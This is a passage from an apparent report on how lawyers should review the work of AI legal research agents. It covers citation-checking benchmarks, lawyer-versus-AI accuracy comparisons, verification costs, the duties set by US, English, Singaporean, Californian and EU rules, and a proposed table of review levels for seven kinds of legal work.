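|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Changed the volume, page or series to an implausible one | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | Put one real case's name with another's citation | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Altered the page number | 52.8% |
| False quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | Changed the meaning of the claim, or used a model's own error | 83.2% |

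Every system had the most trouble with page references. Many free copies of decisions lack the printed reports' page numbers, which are often available only through Westlaw or Lexis. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, so no reader could have checked a page reference against them.

Here recall refers to errors found, and precision to warnings that were right.

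| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Some of the false warnings came from treating a missing record as proof of an error. The test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. The Gemini agent reported 65.9% of them as errors, and the GPT-5 agent 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them by other means, such as a web search. A lawyer who checks citations only in a free database can make the same mistake, and might wrongly accuse an opponent of inventing a case.

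The GPT-5 agent also missed errors because it ran out of steps. Each run was limited to 30 steps, and 36.7% of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined were in citations the agent hadn't reached. In about 40% of runs, it wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup. The passages had a median of only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

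For a reviewer, the GPT-5 agent and Claude Code differ mainly in how much work they create. The table gives rough estimates for a brief with 100 citations, assuming each citation produces at most one warning. The first case applies the benchmark's rates to a brief with 25 errors, roughly the proportion in the test. The second assumes only two errors and keeps the same rate of false warnings per correct citation.

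| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 errors: found | 21 | 16 |
| 25 errors: false warnings | 31 | 5 |
| 2 errors: found on average | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 errors: false warnings | 40 | 6 |

In the brief with two errors, the reviewer would have about 42 warnings to look into with the GPT-5 agent and about eight with Claude Code. At three minutes each, that is two hours of work compared with less than half an hour. But if she checked only the warnings, and each error had an independent chance of detection, at least one error would get past the GPT-5 agent 29% of the time and past Claude Code 61% of the time:

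$$1 - 0.844^2 \approx 29\% \qquad 1 - 0.628^2 \approx 61\%$$

Neither result is good enough for a court filing, where the reviewer has to check every citation anyway. Claude Code is better suited to a second pass after she has done so, since it gave few warnings in the benchmark and most were right. GPT-5 makes more sense if a wrong citation would have serious consequences and nobody else is available to read the brief again. False warnings take time to check, and if 40 out of 42 warnings are wrong, she may also start to dismiss them without looking, much as Claude Code's users approve commands.

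The benchmark may overstate how well the software performs, because a volume number that doesn't exist is easier to catch than the plausible citations that a language model invents, and short passages are easier to check than whole briefs. But the agent also found more than ten mistakes that the original human authors had made, and the scoring presumably counted these as false warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. None of the five error types is an omission, so the benchmark doesn't test for missing authorities.

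### Lawyers and AI products on the same questions

A standard that requires human review assumes that the human is more likely to be right. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, is the best-known comparison of AI and lawyers on legal research, though it is old for this field. The company gave 200 US research questions to four AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) in July 2025, and had lawyers from one firm answer the same questions using any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source.

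The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext, and took about 23 minutes per answer. On an overall score that also counted sources and presentation, the products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

The gap between the products and the lawyers may overstate the difference in ability. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks when they left out an element of the model answer, but fewer of their answers scored zero. They also did better than the products on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer required context or combining several authorities. Each question came with the jurisdiction to search, so the products didn't have to make that choice, which agents can get wrong. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and vLex did. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never took part.

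Even if the figures are only roughly right, a reviewer who replaces the AI's answer with her own whenever they disagree could make the work worse. Treat the scores as the chance of a correct answer, at 80% for the AI and 71% for the lawyer, and assume that their errors are independent:

$$\text{only the AI is right: } 0.80 \times 0.29 \approx 23\%$$

$$\text{only the lawyer is right: } 0.20 \times 0.71 \approx 14\% \qquad \text{both are wrong: } 0.20 \times 0.29 \approx 6\%$$

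If the lawyer always prefers her own answer, she corrects the AI on 14% of the questions and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on 23%. If she instead checks the sources whenever they disagree, and resolves every disagreement correctly, the only errors left are the 6% of questions that both get wrong. The real figure would be higher, because hard questions are hard for both. Still, she can be useful even if she is less accurate overall, because she makes different mistakes from the AI. This is consistent with the Los Angeles trial, where students working alone were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement, but students and assistant together did slightly better than the assistant alone on all but one.

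A review standard should specify what the reviewer does when she disagrees with the AI's answer. A rule such as "A lawyer must review the answer" leaves open whether she goes back to the sources or trusts her first impression.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers may lose most of the time AI saves them once they check its work properly. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he hypothesizes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so the net value will often be negligible. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he also concludes that automated checking doesn't remove this burden, because the checking software may itself be unreliable or opaque. The LePhantomCite results are consistent with that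 concern.

Critics object that he has no new measurements. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) agrees, and also argues that firms adopt AI for the parts of a file where it helps, so a poor result in legal research is no reason to reject it everywhere.

The paradox is easiest to see with numbers. The lawyers in the Vals study took about 23 minutes per question. Suppose that an agent's answer arrives almost at once and cites six authorities, and that checking each takes the lawyer three minutes, or four:

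$$23 - 6 \times 3 = 5 \text{ minutes saved} \qquad 23 - 6 \times 4 = 1 \text{ minute lost}$$

A small change in checking time decides whether the agent saves a lawyer any time. Much of her research time goes into reading authorities, which she has to do whether she or the agent found them. The agent mainly saves her time on finding authorities and writing, so it saves little on a task that is mostly reading.

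For *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, Curl interviewed ten lawyers, including some at large firms. One senior associate had asked a junior colleague to double-check a Microsoft Copilot analysis that was vital to the case, and the checking took more time than the AI had saved. Others checked less when the stakes were lower, and several liked AI best for emails, which they could review at a glance.

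Controlled trials have mostly found savings:

- Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. It made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.
- *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a later trial, with 127 students according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The newer tools also improved quality, and *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the time savings as apparently intact.
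- At the law firm Ashurst, practising lawyers halved their drafting time in a trial that ran from November to March, as Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* reports.

These results don't settle the dispute, because a trial that times people until they hand in their work includes only as much checking as they chose to do. Howe spent six hours on the AI draft in *Farris* without checking its quotations, and such a trial would have counted his brief as fast. To test Yuvaraj's hypothesis, researchers would have to make every participant verify the work to the standard of a court filing, then compare total times. A co-author of the 127-student trial partly agrees with Yuvaraj, acknowledging in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing it directly, especially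 for highly skilled lawyers, though he believes this is changing.

The Los Angeles trial comes closest to a direct test, since the whole task was checking. The assistant cut the average time per requirement by 25.9%, or 12.8 seconds. For a case with seven requirements, that reduces the time from about 5.8 minutes to 4.3. The savings were between 30% and 34% for four requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, and smaller for the chain of ownership, which took more reasoning. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they can produce one.

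The court might not save any staff time, however. Its attorneys already spend only about four minutes on a case, and the aided students took slightly longer. The benefit would be a more accurate review in roughly the same time.

Checking may also take longer as the models change. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. Newer models put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A research agent that takes its citations from a database should make fewer of these errors, but a longer list takes longer to check even if every citation is right.

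### Reviews that help people find errors

The easiest improvement is to show the evidence next to each claim. In the Los Angeles assistant, the language model first extracts quotations from the case file. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model writes its explanation from those that remain, and the student sees the quotation with a link to the page. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations of an AI system's reasoning made people rely too much on wrong answers, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced that overreliance.

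Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, found a similar difference in an experiment with 206 law students. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary of the results, AI highlighting in the original text of a legal complaint cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A lawyer can get some of this benefit from any product by asking for exact quotations and searching for them in the source, as two lawyers Curl interviewed do.

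A list of specific questions probably helps as well. The unaided students in Los Angeles rejected more defective cases than the court had, and they answered a separate question for each requirement, which the court's procedure doesn't call for. But they also had more time and knew they were in a study, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the list.

Reviewers have good reason to search before seeing the agent's answer, but the evidence for doing so is only indirect. *Man and machine* (2026) lists several studies that found anchoring in judges, meaning that a number or answer they saw first pulled their later judgment towards it. It also lists studies of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. A reviewer who has read a confident report is exposed to both. If she writes down her own search terms and expected answer first, she can compare them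 with the report and use the comparison to make the estimate of missing authorities described earlier.

A 2026 trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota complicates this advice. It compared students who used AI from the start with students who used it only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Using AI early tended to improve weak first drafts and worsen the best ones, TaxProf Blog reports. If review works the same way, a reviewer who knows the field should search before reading the agent's report, while a newcomer may gain more from reading the report first and then testing it. But the trial studied drafting, and its authors told Leiter Reports (2026) that they hadn't tested whether AI-assisted review beats a cursory human review.

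Anthropic found that people caught far fewer bad commands after 50 requests than at the start, so a reviewer with 300 possible matches to confirm should work through them in smaller batches, not in one sitting. Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention, so an office that splits the work should check whether its reviewers' results improve. Reducing the total number of requests is safer, because it gives reviewers less to tire them. Rejecting the agent's work should also be easy, since people correct fewer errors when a correction takes effort. For example, a button could send a faulty query back to the agent with the reviewer's comment attached.

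An office can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Someone inserts ten mistakes into a copy of a finished report, such as a changed quotation or a case that went the other way, and counts how many the reviewer finds. Suppose that she finds four of the ten, along with six real errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the report had around 15, and nine are still in it:

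$$\frac{6}{4/10} = 15$$

Planted errors may also make reviewers more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The survey doesn't prove that seeing fabrications made them check more, because the answers were self-reported and careful students may come across more fabrications.

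To test whether a reviewer notices omissions, the office can delete a controlling case from the report, along with every reference to it. Noticing a missing case is the ability that matters most for a search. The office should run both exercises on a copy that nobody can file by accident and keep a list of the changes somewhere else.

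## How much review each kind of legal work needs

An office can measure its reviewers to learn what its checks can catch, but those measurements don't show how many checks to require. A lawyer signing a court brief needs to check an agent's report more closely than a lawyer using the same report to make notes for herself. The difference depends partly on professional duties and partly on how much harm an error would do and to whom.

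### What lawyers' existing duties require

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, writes model rules of professional conduct, which US states adopt with changes. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. She may be able to check less if the tool is made for legal work and her experience with it gives her reason to rely on it.

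The ABA says a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts needn't read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate. Checking a sample works for summaries because each one can be compared with its contract. It works less well for searches, because a good result on one legal question is weak evidence about the next. In the benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues, for instance, scores varied widely between fields of law.

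The duty of competence (Model Rule 1.1) requires as much thoroughness and preparation as the matter reasonably needs. That includes the search, because a lawyer who misses a leading case that any sensible query would have found has prepared badly, even if everything in her memo is true. But the rule doesn't specify which databases or settings to use or what level of recall to reach. Partners and managers must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people who work for them follow the rules, so a partner can't avoid responsibility by having a junior supervise the agent.

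A lawyer must also tell the court about controlling authority that goes directly against her client, if the other side hasn't cited it. Model Rule 3.3 applies only to authority "known to the lawyer", so she hasn't broken it if no query retrieved the adverse case. Her position is less clear if the agent retrieved the case but left it out of the report, so that it appears only in a log she didn't read. The model rules define knowledge as actual knowledge but allow a court to infer it from the circumstances, which might include a log entry. She can avoid the problem by skimming the decisions the agent retrieved but never opened.

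In federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a brief or motion certifies under Rule 11 that she believes, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that her legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A judge who finds that an argument has no legal basis can therefore ask how she researched it, but has little reason to ask if the argument is sound and she merely missed a better one. Discovery has a separate certification requirement under Rule 26(g).

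The Supreme Court of Florida added a narrower promise in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts, including people without a lawyer, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

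Florida's older promise, that there are good grounds for the document, is made only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such qualification, so it is false if a cited case doesn't exist, even if the signer honestly believed it did. The judge can still consider the signer's honesty, because sanctions are optional. The wording is less clear about a real case cited for the opposite of what it decided, as in *Farris*. A brief that omits the controlling case still complies if the citations it does include are accurate.

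Several Florida circuits had required people to disclose their use of AI, but the same court barred local judges from doing so because it wanted one rule for the whole state. With disclosure, an opponent would at least have known when to ask about the search.

### England and Singapore

In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check its accuracy against authoritative sources. These include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty is wider than Florida's because it covers advice to clients as well as court documents. It also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else.

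In one of the two cases before the court, which involved suspected use of AI, reading the statute would have caught an error. A barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision, but the section provides that the council "may" do so.

But opening the statute would not have revealed a missing case. According to the High Court of Justice's summary of their code, solicitors must draw relevant cases to the court's attention, but again only those they are aware of. The barristers' code is stricter and requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the court has all relevant decisions and legislation, which is close to a duty to search well.

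The judges also called on people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make everyone comply, and warned that in future cases of this kind they would ask whether leaders had done so. They wrote that when fake material reaches a court, public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

In its *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Law advises lawyers to specify the jurisdiction, period and sources in their prompts, and to check whether the analysis is complete as well as accurate. It also suggests two levels of oversight. If a task needs legal judgement, a lawyer reviews the output before anyone uses it. For lower-risk tasks with results that are easy to correct, supervisors can check a structured sample.

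The guide isn't binding, and a setting in a prompt is an instruction that no software enforces. The ministry's sample staff policy has a similar gap. It requires employees who rely heavily on AI for a document to keep a copy of the prompt and a list of the material they supplied, but not a record of what the agent sent to the database. A court in Singapore can also ask a lawyer to identify which parts of a document AI produced and explain how she verified them, and a system log would help her answer.

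### What bar associations wrote about agents in 2026

California has the most detailed guidance on agents. Its Supreme Court asked for the guidance in August 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The bar's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that before using an agent, a lawyer should understand which data sources it can access, how it retrieves material and how it commonly fails. The guidance lists "incomplete" output alongside false and fabricated output, and says competence requires more than removing invented citations.

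The bar also expects more oversight as an agent gains autonomy. It treats supervising software agents as part of a lawyer's own duty of competence, so she can't shift any of the blame to the agent. She has to reassess the system periodically because updates can change how it behaves. An agent must never file a document or communicate with a court on its own.

Among the American texts, this guidance comes closest to a duty to review search parameters. But a lawyer can know how a product retrieves cases and still not know which courts it covered in a particular search. The guidance doesn't specifically require her to approve a search plan or keep a log of the queries.

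The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) also concerns agents, but only those that deal with prospective clients. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the bar's answer to whether lawyers may use them is "Yes, qualified". The opinion describes systems that, once they have a goal, create further agents without any human input. If a research agent also works this way, the reviewer needs the logs of all the agents, not just the first.

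Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 also covers agentic tools, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* says that AI creates no new duties and that existing duties apply in a new setting. It applies the same duties to a lawyer working alone as to a large firm, but acknowledges that their resources differ. The proposal below therefore has to work for a lawyer with no colleague to ask.

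### The EU AI Act and research for judges

The European Union's AI Act regulates judges' research tools much more closely than private lawyers' tools. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 of the Act gives the risk of bias, errors and opacity as the reason. A law firm's agent doesn't fall into this category when it researches for a client, even if the resulting brief goes to a judge.

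Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Unlike the American, English and Singaporean texts above, the Act also requires automatic logs. But it doesn't explicitly require the logs of courts' research tools to contain each query and its filters.

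Some systems are exempt from the high-risk category because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. The European Commission cites a tool that drafts small claims decisions as an example that is not exempt, because its work is too close to the decision. A plain search engine for a court library could plausibly qualify for an exemption, but an agent that searches, interprets the results and recommends an answer would be much less likely to.

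The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for courts' research tools and for systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

| Duty or guidance | Binding? | Does it reach the search settings? | What it asks of the output |
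|---|---|---|---|
| US duty of competence | Yes, as each state adopts it | Indirectly, through thoroughness | Work good enough for the matter |
| US duty to disclose adverse authority | Yes, as each state adopts it | No | Controlling authority the lawyer knows of |
| Rule 11 | Yes, in federal civil cases | Indirectly, through "inquiry" | Arguments with a basis in law |
| Florida's signing rule | Yes | No | Authorities that exist, accurately cited |
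| English duty to check AI research | Yes | No | Accuracy against authoritative sources |
| Singapore's guide | No | Yes: jurisdiction, period and sources | Accuracy and completeness |
| California's guidance | Explains rules that are | Partly: data sources and retrieval | Review of all output |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027, for courts' tools | Partly: automatic logs | A person who can override it |

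### When another check is worth its cost

These duties largely leave the amount of checking to the lawyer's judgement. One way to decide is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that the work contains an error, $d$ the chance that the check finds it, and $L$ the loss if the error stays. A check is worth adding if $p \times d \times L$ is greater than its cost.

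Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Adding $d$ matters for legal research because even a careful check can be useless against some errors.

Suppose that a research memo has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, which would cost the client \$20,000. A check that finds 60% of such errors costs \$200. (All the figures here are invented.)

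$$0.05 \times 0.60 \times \$20{,}000 = \$600$$

The check is worth three times what it costs. It leaves 40% of the errors in place, so the chance that the memo still has one is 2%. A second check would find 30% of those:

$$0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times \$20{,}000 = \$120$$

The lawyer should skip the second check if it also costs \$200, but go ahead if she can do it for \$100. The \$120 is an estimate made before the first check. If that check finds an error, she should raise her estimate of $p$ for the rest of the memo, because errors tend to cluster, and the second check may then be worth paying for.

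This calculation is most useful for choosing between checks. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a bad citation and a 5% chance of a missing controlling case, and either would cost \$20,000. Reading every citation finds 90% of the bad ones and none of the missing cases. A second reading finds half of the remaining bad citations. An independent search finds 40% of the missing cases.

| Check | Calculation | Value |
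|---|---|---|
| Read every citation | 3% × 90% × \$20,000 | \$540 |
| Read them all again | 0.3% × 50% × \$20,000 | \$30 |
| Run an independent search | 5% × 40% × \$20,000 | \$400 |

On these figures, an independent search is worth over thirteen times as much as reading the citations a second time.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents miss a controlling authority, but the lawyer can manage without one. She can turn the sum around and ask how likely an error must be to justify the \$200 check:

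$$p > \frac{\$200}{0.60 \times \$20{,}000} \approx 1.7\%$$

She only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1.7%. On the Vals AI leaderboard, even the best model gave a flawed answer to 44% of the questions. Most of those flaws wouldn't cost a client \$20,000, but on a difficult question she would need some confidence to put the chance of a serious flaw below 1.7%. An office can estimate $d$ by planting errors and deleting cases, as described earlier.

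The cost of a check includes the time people spend on its false warnings, which can make a cheap run of citation-checking software expensive.

Small matters look different when many of them share a search plan. For a tenant with a \$1,200 deposit at stake, the check is worth only \$36:

$$0.05 \times 0.60 \times \$1{,}200 = \$36$$

If 50 tenants rely on the same standard plan, and a mistake in it would lose all 50 deposits, checking the plan once is worth \$1,800. An office that handles many small claims can therefore afford a thorough review of its standard plan even if it can't afford one for each client.

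### Checks that apply whatever the sum

A lawyer who followed the calculation strictly would check almost nothing for a client with \$1,200 at stake and no standard plan. The lawyer would still have to verify the authorities in a court filing, because neither Rule 11 nor Florida's rule exempts small claims. A client can choose to save money on research done for her own benefit, but she can't waive her lawyer's duty to the court, since a false citation also wastes the time of the judge and the opponent, who never agreed to the risk.

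The people who choose $L$ also tend to count only their own losses. In the earlier housing office example, 84% of the agent's matches were false. Suppose opening the deed costs \$40 and reveals 90% of the false matches. Correcting a mistake later costs the office \$50 in staff time, but losing her rent support costs the tenant \$5,000.

$$0.84 \times 0.90 \times \$50 \approx \$38 \qquad 0.84 \times 0.90 \times \$5{,}000 = \$3{,}780$$

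If the office counts only its own money, skipping the check looks two dollars cheaper than doing it. If it also counts the tenant's loss, the check is worth nearly a hundred times its cost. Even that higher value is doubtful, because money paid a year later won't undo an eviction.

The person who estimates $p$ often has a reason to make it low, too. A lawyer with a fixed fee keeps the \$200 if she decides the check isn't needed. So it makes sense to fix a minimum set of checks in advance and use the calculation only for any beyond that. For a court filing, the minimum is that somebody confirms every authority, quotation and holding and runs each authority through a citator. For a decision against a person, somebody opens the source record behind every harmful match, and the person gets a chance to answer before the decision takes effect.

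A minimum level of review makes small cases more expensive to run, so some people may go without a lawyer. Lawyers can reduce the expense by citing fewer authorities. A \$1,200 dispute rarely needs twelve, and checking two properly takes a fraction of the time.

### A proposal for seven kinds of work

The table below is a proposal based on the duties above and the calculation and evidence from earlier sections. No court or bar association has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. "Full plan" means the ten settings in the earlier checklist, from the legal question to the stopping rule.

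| Work | Approved before the run | Checked in full | Sampled or tested | Who checks | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | Question, jurisdiction and dates | The authorities that the conclusion depends on | Whether the agent found a case held back from it | The lawyer who will use the memo | The report, marked with what nobody checked |
| Client advice | Full plan | Every authority cited | An independent search in different words | The lawyer who gives the advice | Plan, queries and date of the search |
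| Court filing | Full plan | Every citation, quotation and holding; later treatment on the day of filing | An independent search, in a second database if one point decides the case | The lawyer who signs | Plan, system log and a copy of each authority |
| Discovery response | The collection, the definition of relevance and the validation test | Possibly privileged documents; key people's messages around the crucial dates | A random sample of everything not handed over, read blind | A lawyer who knows the case | Fixed list of documents, every prompt and the sample results |
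| Due diligence | List of risks, company names past and present, and sources | Every serious finding; the most valuable contracts | Contracts that the agent reported as clean, by type | The deal lawyer, with specialists where needed | What the agent searched and what nobody read |
| Record search affecting a person's rights | Match rule, threshold and sources | Every harmful match, against the source record | Rejected pairs near the threshold; labelled pairs | A trained official; somebody else decides disputes | Both records, the score, the person's answer and the outcome |
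| Research for a judge | Full plan, with software that blocks the open web | Every authority the decision relies on | Comparison with both sides' briefs; an independent search | The judge, or a clerk who did not run the agent | System log and any authority that neither side cited |

The main danger with an internal memo is that a colleague will copy parts of it into a brief months later and assume that somebody checked them. The lawyer should therefore note what she didn't check at the top of the memo, not in a separate file. Text that is reused in advice or a filing needs the checks for that row, including a new citator check.

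The proposal gives client advice almost as much review as a court filing, though the formal duties are lighter. When a brief leaves out a controlling case, the opponent or the judge may still find it, but no opponent has a reason to look for a case missing from advice, and the client may drop a good claim or sign a bad contract as a result. The proposal therefore requires advice to be checked with an independent search, even when every citation is correct. The search can be short if the question is simple.

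Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes before it buys a company. Lawyers may have to look through thousands of contracts for clauses that could hurt the buyer, such as one that lets a customer leave if the company is sold. ABA Formal Opinion 512 would let them test the agent on a subset, which is reasonable for most of the contracts. But if 20 contracts out of 2,000 bring in most of the revenue, a person should read all 20, because a random sample of 100 would probably include no more than one of them.

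An agent that works for a US judge needs a stricter limit on sources. The ABA's model code of judicial conduct forbids judges from investigating the facts of a case themselves, including online. An agent with access to the open web could look up a witness or a company while searching for law, and the judge might read what it found before she realised where it came from. It makes sense to enforce the limit in software, because she can't easily forget a fact once she has read it.

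Unlike lawyers, the judge can also compare the agent's results with the searches of two opponents, each of whom has a reason to find what the other left out. If both briefs cite a case that the agent missed, its search was faulty. If the agent finds an important case that neither brief cites, the judge should ask the parties to comment before she relies on it. The High Court of Justice quotes guidance to English judges that AI tools are a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently, though they may remind her of material she would recognise as correct.

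The standard in the record-search row is stricter than the US accuracy duty for consumer reports, which allows some false matches. It is stricter because the person affected usually learns of a match only after losing something.

Review should also increase if the authorities conflict, the product is new to the office or the decision will be hard to reverse. Singapore's Ministry of Law adds that people should examine AI output more closely outside their own field. A lawyer who rarely handles tax should review a tax memo as closely as she would review advice. A lawyer who works alone can't get a second reader, but writing and running her own search before she opens the agent's report is a fair substitute.

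### Uniform review, risk-based review or preset limits

Under the proposal, review varies by type of work. An office could instead review everything the same way, or rely mainly on restricting what the agent can do.

Uniform review means that a lawyer fully checks every document that AI helped to produce. The rule is easy to explain and audit, and nobody can escape it by calling a case low-risk. It works well in an office that produces a few important documents. But reviewers have limited attention. The Los Angeles court attorneys looked quickly at every request for a default judgment, and some with disqualifying defects still got through. An office that orders full review of everything without hiring more people may get the same quick look at every document, including the two or three that needed an afternoon of review.

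Risk-based review, which the ABA and Singapore's Ministry of Law both favour, reserves lawyers' time for the documents that need it. But a lawyer has to judge the risk before knowing what the agent missed, and the agent's answer may not show that anything is missing. Suppose a client asks whether she still has time to sue over a fall on a broken pavement. The question looks quick to check and the answer well known, so her lawyer would put it in the lowest risk category. But if the city owns the pavement, a much shorter deadline may apply, and an agent that searched only the general rule would miss it.

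Classifying work by its use, as the proposal does, helps a little, because a lawyer can't easily pretend that a court filing is an internal memo. The office also needs to test its low categories. It could pick 50 low-risk memos a year at random and give each an independent search. If 10% of them had a serious omission and the search found 60% of these, the office would expect to find three. The chance that it would find none is small:

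$$(1 - 0.10 \times 0.60)^{50} \approx 4.5\%$$

If a year of checks turns up no problems, that would be decent evidence that the true rate is below 10%. Three or four problems would show that the office's lowest category is too lenient.

The third approach relies mainly on limits set before the agent starts work. The office decides which sources the agent can search, which files it can open and where it must stop. The Filevine article in National Law Review recommends a version with a defined scope, a record of the agent's decisions and human approval for anything consequential. California's ban on autonomous court filings is a similar limit. Software applies such limits as reliably to the five-hundredth query as to the first, which no human reviewer can do.

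Limits work well for preventing actions, such as opening another client's file, but poorly for checking content. A permission doesn't give the agent the phrase "necessitous and compelling", which Pennsylvania decisions use. The software will also apply a wrong limit in every matter until somebody notices.

Some critics think lawyers shouldn't have to supervise an agent's steps at all. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* asks for an exception for agentic work, so that thoroughly verifying the final output would satisfy a lawyer's duties. Without the exception, the article predicts, firms that work in several states will configure their tools to meet California's rules everywhere, and some lawyers will ignore the rules and face discipline.

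The objection is persuasive against any rule that makes a lawyer approve each step, since people who approve one request after another soon pay less attention, as Anthropic's testers did. But checking only the final output isn't enough, because it won't include a case that the agent's queries missed. If a lawyer approves the search plan and later tests for omissions, two reviews are needed no matter how many queries the agent sends.

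An office can combine these policies. Preset limits suit anything that software can decide without understanding the law, such as file access, query logging and the ban on filing. The minimum checks on court filings and harmful matches should be uniform, since a lawyer or official could otherwise find reasons to skip them. Risk is the best guide to how thoroughly to look for missing authorities, which can take ten minutes with a held-back case or a full day with a second database.
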